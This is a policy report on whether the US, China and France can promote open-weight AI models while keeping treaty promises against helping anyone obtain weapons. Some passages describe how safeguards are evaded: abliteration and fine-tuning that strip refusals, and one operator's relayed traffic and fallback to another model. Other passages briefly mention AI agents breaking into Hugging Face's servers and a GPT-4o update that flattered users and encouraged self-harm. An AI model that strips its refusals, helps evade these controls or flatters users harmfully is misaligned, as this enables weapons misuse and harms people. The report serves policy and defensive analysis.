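# Government support for open-weight AI and promises to prevent AI help with weapons

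## What are open weights, and what would a state be certifying?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. The United States, China and France all encourage companies to publish such models. All three have also committed not to help anyone obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a capable enough model could provide that help to people unknown to its developer. Whether a state can promote open-weight models and still assure other states that it is keeping its commitments depends partly on how the models work and partly on exactly what it has promised.

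### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the function turns a user's text into a reply, and a modern model has billions of them. The developer sets them during training by running the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusting them a little at a time. Any chemistry or virology the model can reproduce is stored in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing.

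Developers vary in how much access they give to their models. Nobody outside Google can use its Flamingo model. Other models are available only through an application, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. All of these count as closed models. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight because anyone can download their weights. A few developers also publish the training data and code, with or without limits on use.

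Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few conditions on users. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training code and data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. Outsiders can therefore run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what it was trained on. The distinction matters less for weapons assistance (help from a model that brings someone closer to making or using a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon), because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

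Control is the more important difference. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what, while an open-weight model is a file that others can adapt and pass on. But many people use open-weight models through cloud companies that run them for a fee and can filter and log requests much as the developer of a closed model does. A customer who dislikes the host's rules, though, can move to another host or download the file.

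Governments want open weights because publishing them has advantages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, gives several examples: hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their needs, and outside researchers can check a developer's claims. Open weights also help security staff. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the company used open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that episode and a July 2026 letter in which more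 than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone wants a model's help making a virus spread more easily. With a hosted closed model, the user first needs an account, and the company can decline to serve certain people or countries. The request goes to the company's servers, where a classifier, a separate program trained to spot dangerous content, can block it. If the classifier lets it through, the model may still refuse, since developers train models to decline such requests. The company can also keep a log, and staff who notice a pattern can investigate, close the account and inform the authorities.

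Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that went through nearly all of these stages. In May 2026 a safety classifier on Claude, the company's model, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, in ways that affected its transmissibility and ability to escape immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, which was one reason Anthropic's staff investigated further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service and disguised its traffic by routing it through American infrastructure. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. Anthropic does not claim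 that the scientists intended harm.

The controls worked only in part. The operator returned within days. It had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and it used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of requests from Anthropic. In two other cases, on toxins and venoms, the classifier largely did not interfere with the work, because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons agents and the researchers were working on new compounds with plausible medical uses. A closed model is therefore no guarantee against weapons assistance, but Anthropic did have repeated chances to see a request, find out who was behind it and act, including after the operator returned.

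Most of those chances are gone once a user downloads a copy. The user gets the weights from Hugging Face or another site and runs them on a private machine, without an account with the developer or a check on the user's country. The developer may have supplied a filter with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable it. The trained refusals do come with the weights, but a user can try to remove them by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. Test results are mixed on how well newer safeguards resist. Many users can instead download a model that someone else has already altered. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". The developer receives no logs to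 investigate and has no account to close.

The same Anthropic report describes a surveillance case, unrelated to weapons, that shows the limits of banning a user. A consultant had used Claude to write software for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models on the customer's premises. Closing the consultant's account disrupted the engineering work but did not affect the deployed product.

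Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model's weights are published. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that once one such actor has made a harmful version, it can pass that version to many others. Controls outside the model also remain available. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen an order regardless of which model the customer consulted.

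### Copies, derivatives and recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues compare the two releases because OpenAI could not have reversed the second in the same way. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

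Hosting sites can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Determined users can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem either, because the developer cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the dangerous behaviour has a reason to keep the old file.

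People also turn the copies into new models, called derivatives, by altering, compressing or further training them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 942 million of these downloads and for 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026.

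These figures are rough, and nobody has a list of all the copies in existence. Automated software that repeatedly fetches the same model inflates the download count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one. The count of derivatives includes only those whose makers posted them on Hugging Face and labelled the parent model, so it misses any made in private. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far below the size of the most capable ones, so the total measures spread better than it measures danger.

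Derivatives cross borders as easily as the originals. A firm in one country may train a model, a volunteer in a second may compress it, and someone elsewhere may fine-tune the result and post it under a new name. Each stage makes it harder to say who should answer for harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight misuse a shared international interest because the risks spread internationally and irreversibly after release.

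### Three promises

A government that declares it will not let AI help anyone obtain weapons could mean quite different things:

- A promise of abstention covers the state's own conduct. Its officials, and people acting on its orders, will not use or supply AI models to help anyone obtain such weapons.
- A promise of care covers the state's conduct towards companies in its jurisdiction. It will take reasonable steps to stop them from releasing models that give weapons assistance, for example by requiring pre-release evaluation (testing for dangerous capabilities before publication) and by acting on warnings.
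- A promise of outcome covers the models themselves. No model from the state's territory will in fact give anyone weapons assistance.

A hypothetical case shows how they differ. Fjellmark, a company in Norland, wants to publish the weights of a strong language model. The law there requires it to give the model to a government laboratory first. The laboratory's staff remove the refusals, train the model further on biology papers and have volunteers plan experiments with and without it. The volunteers do no better with it than with models already on the internet, so the marginal uplift, the help that this model adds to what people could already get, appears to be nil. Fjellmark publishes the weights. Five months later, a hobbyist abroad fine-tunes the model on a collection of technical notes that the laboratory never had and posts the new version online. A small group in another country downloads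 that version and gets past a step in producing a weapon after being stuck on that step for a year.

Norland has kept its promise of abstention, because no official was involved with the group. It has also kept its promise of care, unless someone can show that the laboratory's testing fell short of what was reasonable at the time. It has broken its promise of outcome. Once officials learn of the group, they can ask websites to delete the derivative and can warn other governments, but they cannot switch off the copy that the group is using.

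Norland might reply that the harmful model came from the hobbyist and not from Fjellmark. A promise about outcomes has to settle who is responsible for altered models, and there is no obvious answer. Lambert and Brand assign each model to a region by the headquarters of the organisation that released it, which they admit is an imperfect proxy. If the promise leaves out derivatives, it covers little that matters, because a person who wants a weapon is likely to use an altered copy. If it includes them, Norland is answering for the acts of strangers in other countries. The threshold for "help" is just as hard to set. A state could limit its promise to marginal uplift, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even if each looked acceptable by itself.

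A state can also keep a promise of outcome while breaking a promise of care, if it tests nothing and nobody happens to misuse its models. If an intelligence officer secretly gives a militia a specially trained derivative of a model, the state breaks its promise of abstention, however careful the country's companies have been.

### Certification and verification

Certification is a state's formal statement to other states that it is meeting a commitment. Verification is how the other states check that statement without relying on trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. It distinguishes verification from domestic regulation because regulators worry about evasion by companies, while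 treaty partners have to allow for evasion by the state itself, which might spend billions of dollars on it.

Research on verification treats an AI treaty as a possibility and starts from the concern that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Older weapons treaties addressed a similar concern with inspection. In the foreword to a United Nations expert report on verification, the Secretary-General credited the Chemical Weapons Convention with the most far-reaching verification arrangements of any disarmament agreement. Its inspectors visit plants and examine stocks of chemicals, which, unlike published weights, stay in a known place between visits.

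What a state would have to certify depends on what it promised. If it promised abstention, it would certify what its own officials have done. If it promised care, it would certify its record of laws, tests and responses to warnings. If it promised an outcome, it would certify how every copy and derivative of the weights behaves, including those it has no way of discovering. Only the first two certificates cover things the state controls, and how much a state could prove in each case is a separate question.

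Government support for open weights widens the gap, in part by adding to the number of such models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judges that the Chinese government's support has played a substantial role, though not the only one, in the success of the country's open-weight developers. Each release that a government encourages adds a model, and in time its derivatives, to what a promise of outcome would cover. It also removes the accounts, filters, logs and bans through which the developer, and the state behind it, could have supervised the model's use. Publication does bring in many more people to look for flaws, as supporters of openness can argue, but a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model cannot take back the copies. A government could avoid the difficulty by promising only abstention and care, but its neighbours are worried about whether somebody gets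 a weapon, and neither promise settles that.

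## What have governments promised about AI and weapons?

No state has accepted a binding ban specifically on AI help with weapons. The United States, China and France have all accepted binding duties not to help others obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but the main texts date from between 1968 and 2004 and do not mention AI. Since 2023, governments have issued statements that do mention AI, but none is legally binding and only a few deal with weapons in any detail.

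A treaty binds the states that join it, and the UN Security Council can bind every UN member when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. If a state breaks either kind of duty, other states can demand that it stop and make amends. A government that ignores a summit declaration may be embarrassed, but it has broken no law. Companies such as Meta or DeepSeek are subject to national law, so a weapons treaty normally applies to them only after a state has written its terms into legislation.

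### The weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons. Under Article III, a party must not transfer these weapons, or the agents, toxins and equipment for them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It must also not assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them.

This wording fits AI badly. The duty on transfers is hard to apply to a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, because the model provides knowledge rather than an agent or equipment. The duty on assistance does not obviously apply if a private group receives the explanation, because the group is not a state. The parties have tried to narrow the gap at their review conferences by agreeing that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient at international, national or subnational level. Lawyers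 take such agreements into account when interpreting a treaty, but a state could still cite the original wording to dispute the point.

Article IV covers private conduct by requiring each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. In the terms used above, this is close to a promise of care, but it concerns the place where someone makes the weapon. In the hypothetical case of Norland, the country where the group worked had the Article IV duty to stop it. Norland's own duty to supervise its AI company is much less clear. Norland could also cite Article X, under which the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

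The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no such gap for private groups. Under Article I(1)(d), a party must never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its nationals abroad, to do anything the convention forbids to states. That includes assistance, so a state has to make it a crime for a company to assist a chemical weapons programme anywhere in the world. The US federal criminal code does this by punishing anyone who knowingly assists another person, in any way, to make or use a chemical weapon. The equivalent US offence for biological weapons covers knowing assistance to a foreign state or an organisation.

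The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States, China and France. Under Article I, these states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any state without nuclear weapons make or acquire them. As in the biological convention, the promise not to help does not mention private groups. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, have no comparable treaty, although a 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires its parties to criminalise their use by individuals. None of these agreements covers help with cyberattacks.

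### Resolution 1540 and its national reports

The Security Council closed much of the gap on private groups by adopting Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology was exposed. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution's main duties bind all UN members, including those that have not joined the treaties.

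States must refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons, and forbid anyone from assisting or financing those activities. They must also keep effective controls over "related materials", including border and export controls. The resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, make or use the weapons, and that are covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists.

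The law against assisting is the part most relevant to an AI company. It applies to the company's conduct and covers all three kinds of weapon, so a state that let a firm knowingly teach a terrorist group virology would be in breach. The duty to control related materials has less effect. Software can count as technology, but a general-purpose language model is not covered unless a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national list includes it. A government could extend the duty to models by adding them to its own list, though a government that promotes open weights has a reason not to.

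The resolution also created a Security Council committee and called on states to report to it on what they have done. Nearly all have reported, including the United States, China and France. The committee's experts put each country's information into a standard table, known as a matrix, that lists its laws and enforcement measures for each obligation. These reports are the closest existing thing to a certificate that a state is keeping weapons out of private hands, but they are weak evidence. States largely describe their own laws, the committee does not inspect or punish, and the Council only requested the reports, though it ordered the laws and controls. The matrix was developed around laboratories, materials and borders. A state could add an account of how it tests AI models, but the resolution does not expressly require one.

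### Could publishing a model count as assistance?

Suppose Fjellmark, the company in Norland, publishes a general-purpose model that helps a group make a nerve agent. Whether Norland has assisted the group depends first on whether the publication counts as Norland's act. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A private company's act counts as the state's when the company exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Subsidies and supportive speeches do not normally amount to control. If a government laboratory publishes the weights, however, the act is the state's.

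A government's policy of promoting open weights is also its own act. The treaties forbid governments to encourage the making of weapons, but encouraging companies to publish general-purpose software is different unless something links it to weapons-making. Most of the legal argument is about whether that link requires knowledge or intent.

Norland's lawyers would say that assistance requires both knowledge and intent. Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for helping another state to break the law only if it knows the circumstances, and the Commission's commentary adds that the state must mean to facilitate the wrongful act. Fjellmark published its model for everyone, for millions of ordinary uses, and neither the company nor the government had heard of the group. American criminal law treats information similarly. It punishes a person who distributes instructions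 for making a weapon of mass destruction if he intends someone to use them in a violent crime, or if he knows that the particular recipient intends to. It does not cover a publisher of chemistry textbooks, who has neither that intent nor that knowledge. A broader reading of "assist" would also make universities, scientific journals and search engines offenders, which the parties can hardly have intended when they promised one another scientific exchange.

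The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article I(1)(d) of the chemical convention, which applies "in any way" and to "anyone", and does not contain the word "knowingly". Article 16 was written for help between states, so it does not settle what a weapons treaty means by assistance to a private group. Even if a state must know that it is helping, it need not know which person it is helping. If Norland's laboratory had found that the model, with its refusals removed, took beginners past the hardest steps in making a nerve agent, and officials knew people would remove the refusals soon after release, they would know that the model would probably help someone make a chemical weapon, although not who or when. If they then paid for its publication, they would find it difficult to say that they had merely supported software.

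No international court has decided the point. For an ordinary model that adds little to what is already on the internet, Norland's argument is much stronger, because the opposing argument would prohibit a great deal of normal science. Norland's argument weakens as the measured uplift rises, and weakens further if the state itself publishes the model or orders its release. But a duty that depends on knowledge can discourage governments from testing their companies' models, because they may learn something that makes them responsible when they could otherwise have pleaded ignorance.

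Ignorance is a weaker defence when a state has a duty to prevent something. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), a case on the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice held that a state is complicit only if its officials were at least aware of what was happening, but that it fails in its duty to prevent if it should normally have been aware of a serious danger and manifestly did not do what was in its power. This is a duty of conduct, so a state that takes all reasonable measures does not breach it merely because the crime occurs. The court limited its reasoning to genocide. But if a court applied the same reasoning to Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, refusing to test a powerful model would weaken a state's defence, at least where someone made the weapon within its jurisdiction.

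At least one government has treated publication as a proliferation matter. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published a paper on how his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that decision aside on procedural grounds in 2015. The government thus claimed a power to stop publication, but only over one paper on one listed virus, and the paper was eventually published. A general-purpose model is much further from a weapon than that paper was, but unlike the paper, it can answer follow-up questions.

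### Summit declarations and national statements

The first declaration on advanced AI that all three governments supported came from the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In it, 28 countries and the European Union said they were especially concerned about risks from advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Bletchley Declaration places a particularly strong responsibility for safety on developers and mentions testing as one way to meet it. The governments resolved to work together to understand the risks, but did not promise to prevent the release of any model.

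The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 goes further on weapons. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States and France, and from the European Union recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also undertook to work on thresholds before the next summit, in France. A threshold is a level of capability at which a risk would be severe without further safeguards. The statement is the closest a group of governments has come to describing AI help with weapons in an agreed text, but it describes only a danger and a plan of work. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

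At the Paris summit in February 2025, France, China and about sixty other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. The statement mentions safety and trust in general terms but does not address weapons or set thresholds for AI assistance with them. France and the United States had both signed an earlier statement that did address weapons.

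In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal groups. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee warned in its AI safety governance framework that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The initiative is a diplomatic proposal and the framework is technical guidance, so other states cannot enforce either one. But the two documents make it hard for Beijing to claim that it was unaware of the problem.

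In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This would be a considerable change, because the convention has no inspectorate. Trump proposed using AI to check whether states are making biological weapons, but he did not offer to let others check whether American AI models help people make them.

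In the same week, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on internationally enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates, AI scientists and former heads of state, along with dozens of organisations. Most signatories are not governments, and the American, Chinese and French governments have not signed. The call is evidence of what many experts want, but it does not show that any state has accepted such limits.

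### Promises by companies

Companies have made more specific promises than governments have. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Meta, the French company Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, all of which have published open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments.

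The leading American companies made a further promise to their own government on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). External auditors could produce evidence that the US government might one day show to other governments, but the accord does not require it to share that evidence, and the companies have made no promise to China or France.

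### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current dialogue dates from May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing that their governments should hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They described these in similar terms, except that the American side used "SI", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

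Such a channel could be useful for open-weight models. If American testers discovered that an altered Chinese model gave real help with a pathogen, they could tell Chinese officials, who could ask hosting sites to remove it. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. An investor who spoke to AFP asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the line. Neither government has promised to report a dangerous model, or to act when the other reports one.

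The closest the talks have come to pre-release evaluation was a remark earlier in November by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. Shared methods would matter for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. But an exchange of methods would leave each country free to test as much or as little as it liked.

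Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of the meeting. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not report any remark by Trump on AI or mention private groups or AI help with weapons.

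The American account came mostly from interviews and a press briefing. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The White House issued a fact sheet on the trip that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would in any case limit only what armed forces do with AI, not what a private person can do with a downloaded model.

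On the same day, Trump announced something potentially broader, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told NBC that the two had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported, citing Reuters. During the Shenzhen summit, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. These positions could be reconciled if the guardrails turn out to be bilateral and voluntary, though such an arrangement would still fall short of a ban.

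The only joint text on weapons from the Shenzhen meeting concerned nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

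### Where the three countries stand

Existing binding law on AI includes no promise between states to prevent AI from helping with weapons. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on companies that offer the most capable models in France and the other member states. The table lists the three countries alongside the instruments described above.

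| Instrument | Binding in law? | Mentions AI? | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, on parties | No | Party | Party | Party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, on parties | No | Party | Party | Party |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | Yes, on nuclear-weapon states | No | Party | Party | Party |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Yes, on all UN members; reports requested | No | Bound; has reported | Bound; has reported | Bound; has reported |
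| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | No | Yes | No part | Issued it | No part |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | No | Yes, with chemical and biological weapons | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | No | Yes | Several companies, including Meta | Zhipu AI | Mistral AI |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | Yes | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
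| Proposal on biological weapons verification (2025) | No | Yes, as a tool for checking states | Proposed it | No part | No part |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | No | Yes | Government did not sign | Government did not sign | Government did not sign |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | No | Yes | Agreed | Agreed | No part |
| White House accord (2026) | No | Yes | President and six companies signed | No part | No part |
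| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (2026) | No; unwritten | Yes | Bessent announced it | Official account mentions only human control of AI in general | No part |

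## How does the United States promote open-weight models, and with what checks?

The United States government encourages companies to publish open-weight models but leaves the decision to each company. Federal staff test some models for dangerous capabilities, but by December 2026 neither Congress nor the president had made publication depend on a test. Most restrictions that officials discussed during 2026 concerned Chinese models, and the officials' reasons had little to do with biological or chemical weapons.

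### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a study of open weights that President Biden requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and of information already in circulation, which is the reasoning behind marginal uplift. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government to monitor the models. Officials would collect evidence on what open models could do, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and restrict access if the risk became serious enough.

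The Biden administration took a similar position in January 2025 in the AI diffusion rule, which mainly concerned exports of advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted published weights, so a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them without one. The Commerce Department reasoned that, for the moment, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The exemption also fits an older principle of American export law, which generally does not restrict software and technology that anyone may freely obtain. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

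### What the Action Plan tells agencies to do

The White House set out its policy on 23 July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan. AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, hosts the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is not a statute, and its instructions to agencies are labelled "recommended policy actions".

Its section on open models gives commercial, scientific and strategic reasons for supporting them. Start-ups can use the models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards in some areas of business and research, and the White House wants those standards to be American and "founded on American values". It leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer"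 but thinks the government should create a supportive environment.

The plan lists five actions. The first is to make computing power easier to buy. Buying a large amount often requires a long contract with a large cloud provider, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. The plan proposes spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, so that small buyers could purchase computing for a short period or fix a price ahead of time. The second and third actions concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. Agencies are to bring in more resources from technology companies and prepare the programme for permanent operation. The fourth is a new national plan for AI research. For the fifth, NTIA, which a year earlier had advised monitoring open models for danger, is to bring interested groups together to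 help small and medium-sized firms adopt them.

The plan deals with weapons in a separate section on national security, which warns that the most powerful systems may pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests American and foreign models, is to lead the testing. It is to evaluate leading models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and examine foreign rivals' models for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence. Agencies are to recruit more AI researchers and keep their tests up to date. Another section asks for guidelines, testbeds and twice-yearly meetings to improve the science of evaluation, and suggests that regulators might eventually use evaluations when they apply existing law.

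The plan's biosecurity section is firmer. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share data so that a customer refused by one company could not simply go to another.

The plan does not make the release of a model depend on a test. The section on open models requires no evaluation, and the sections on evaluation do not specify what should happen if a model performs too well at weapons tasks. CAISI could find that a model helps beginners to make a pathogen, and under the plan the developer could still publish the weights. The White House was willing to enforce a check on DNA suppliers, who sell materials for a biological weapon, but it let developers decide whether to release a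 model that might explain how to use those materials.

A defender of the plan could answer that testing the leading closed models gives early warning. The plan describes the risks in American models as a likely preview of what adversaries will soon have. Open models have usually trailed the leading closed ones, so officials might learn of a dangerous capability months before it appeared in weights that anyone could download. That would give them time to tighten DNA screening or prepare vaccines, but the plan gives them no way to prevent the weights from being published.

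### Support for many companies

American companies have published several strong open-weight models since then. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b less than two weeks after the plan appeared. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, gives later examples, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and the start-up Reflection AI's Beam. Public money has played a smaller part. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. The federal share is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

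The US government thus supports open-weight models as a class and has not chosen a national champion, a company it favours as the country's contender in a strategic industry. Cheaper computing would help Meta's rivals as much as Meta. Officials therefore have less reason to protect any one publisher from an embarrassing test result, though they still have a stake in the reputation of American open models as a group.

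Individual companies can still have influence. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia benefits from open weights both as a publisher of models and as the main seller of the chips that run them.

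The support has not yet put American models in the lead. According to the Hindustan Times report, the three most used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but they can switch easily, so their choices are a fair sign of which models offer good value.

### A voluntary test for cyberattack help

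On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on testing AI models before release, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

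Three features of the order limit its value as a check on open weights. It is voluntary, and it states that its section on testing does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing a model. The benchmark concerns cyberattacks, so a model that helped with pathogens but not with hacking would not qualify. The arrangement is also designed for models released in stages, first to officials, then to trusted partners, then to everyone, whereas a company that posts weights online releases them to everyone at once.

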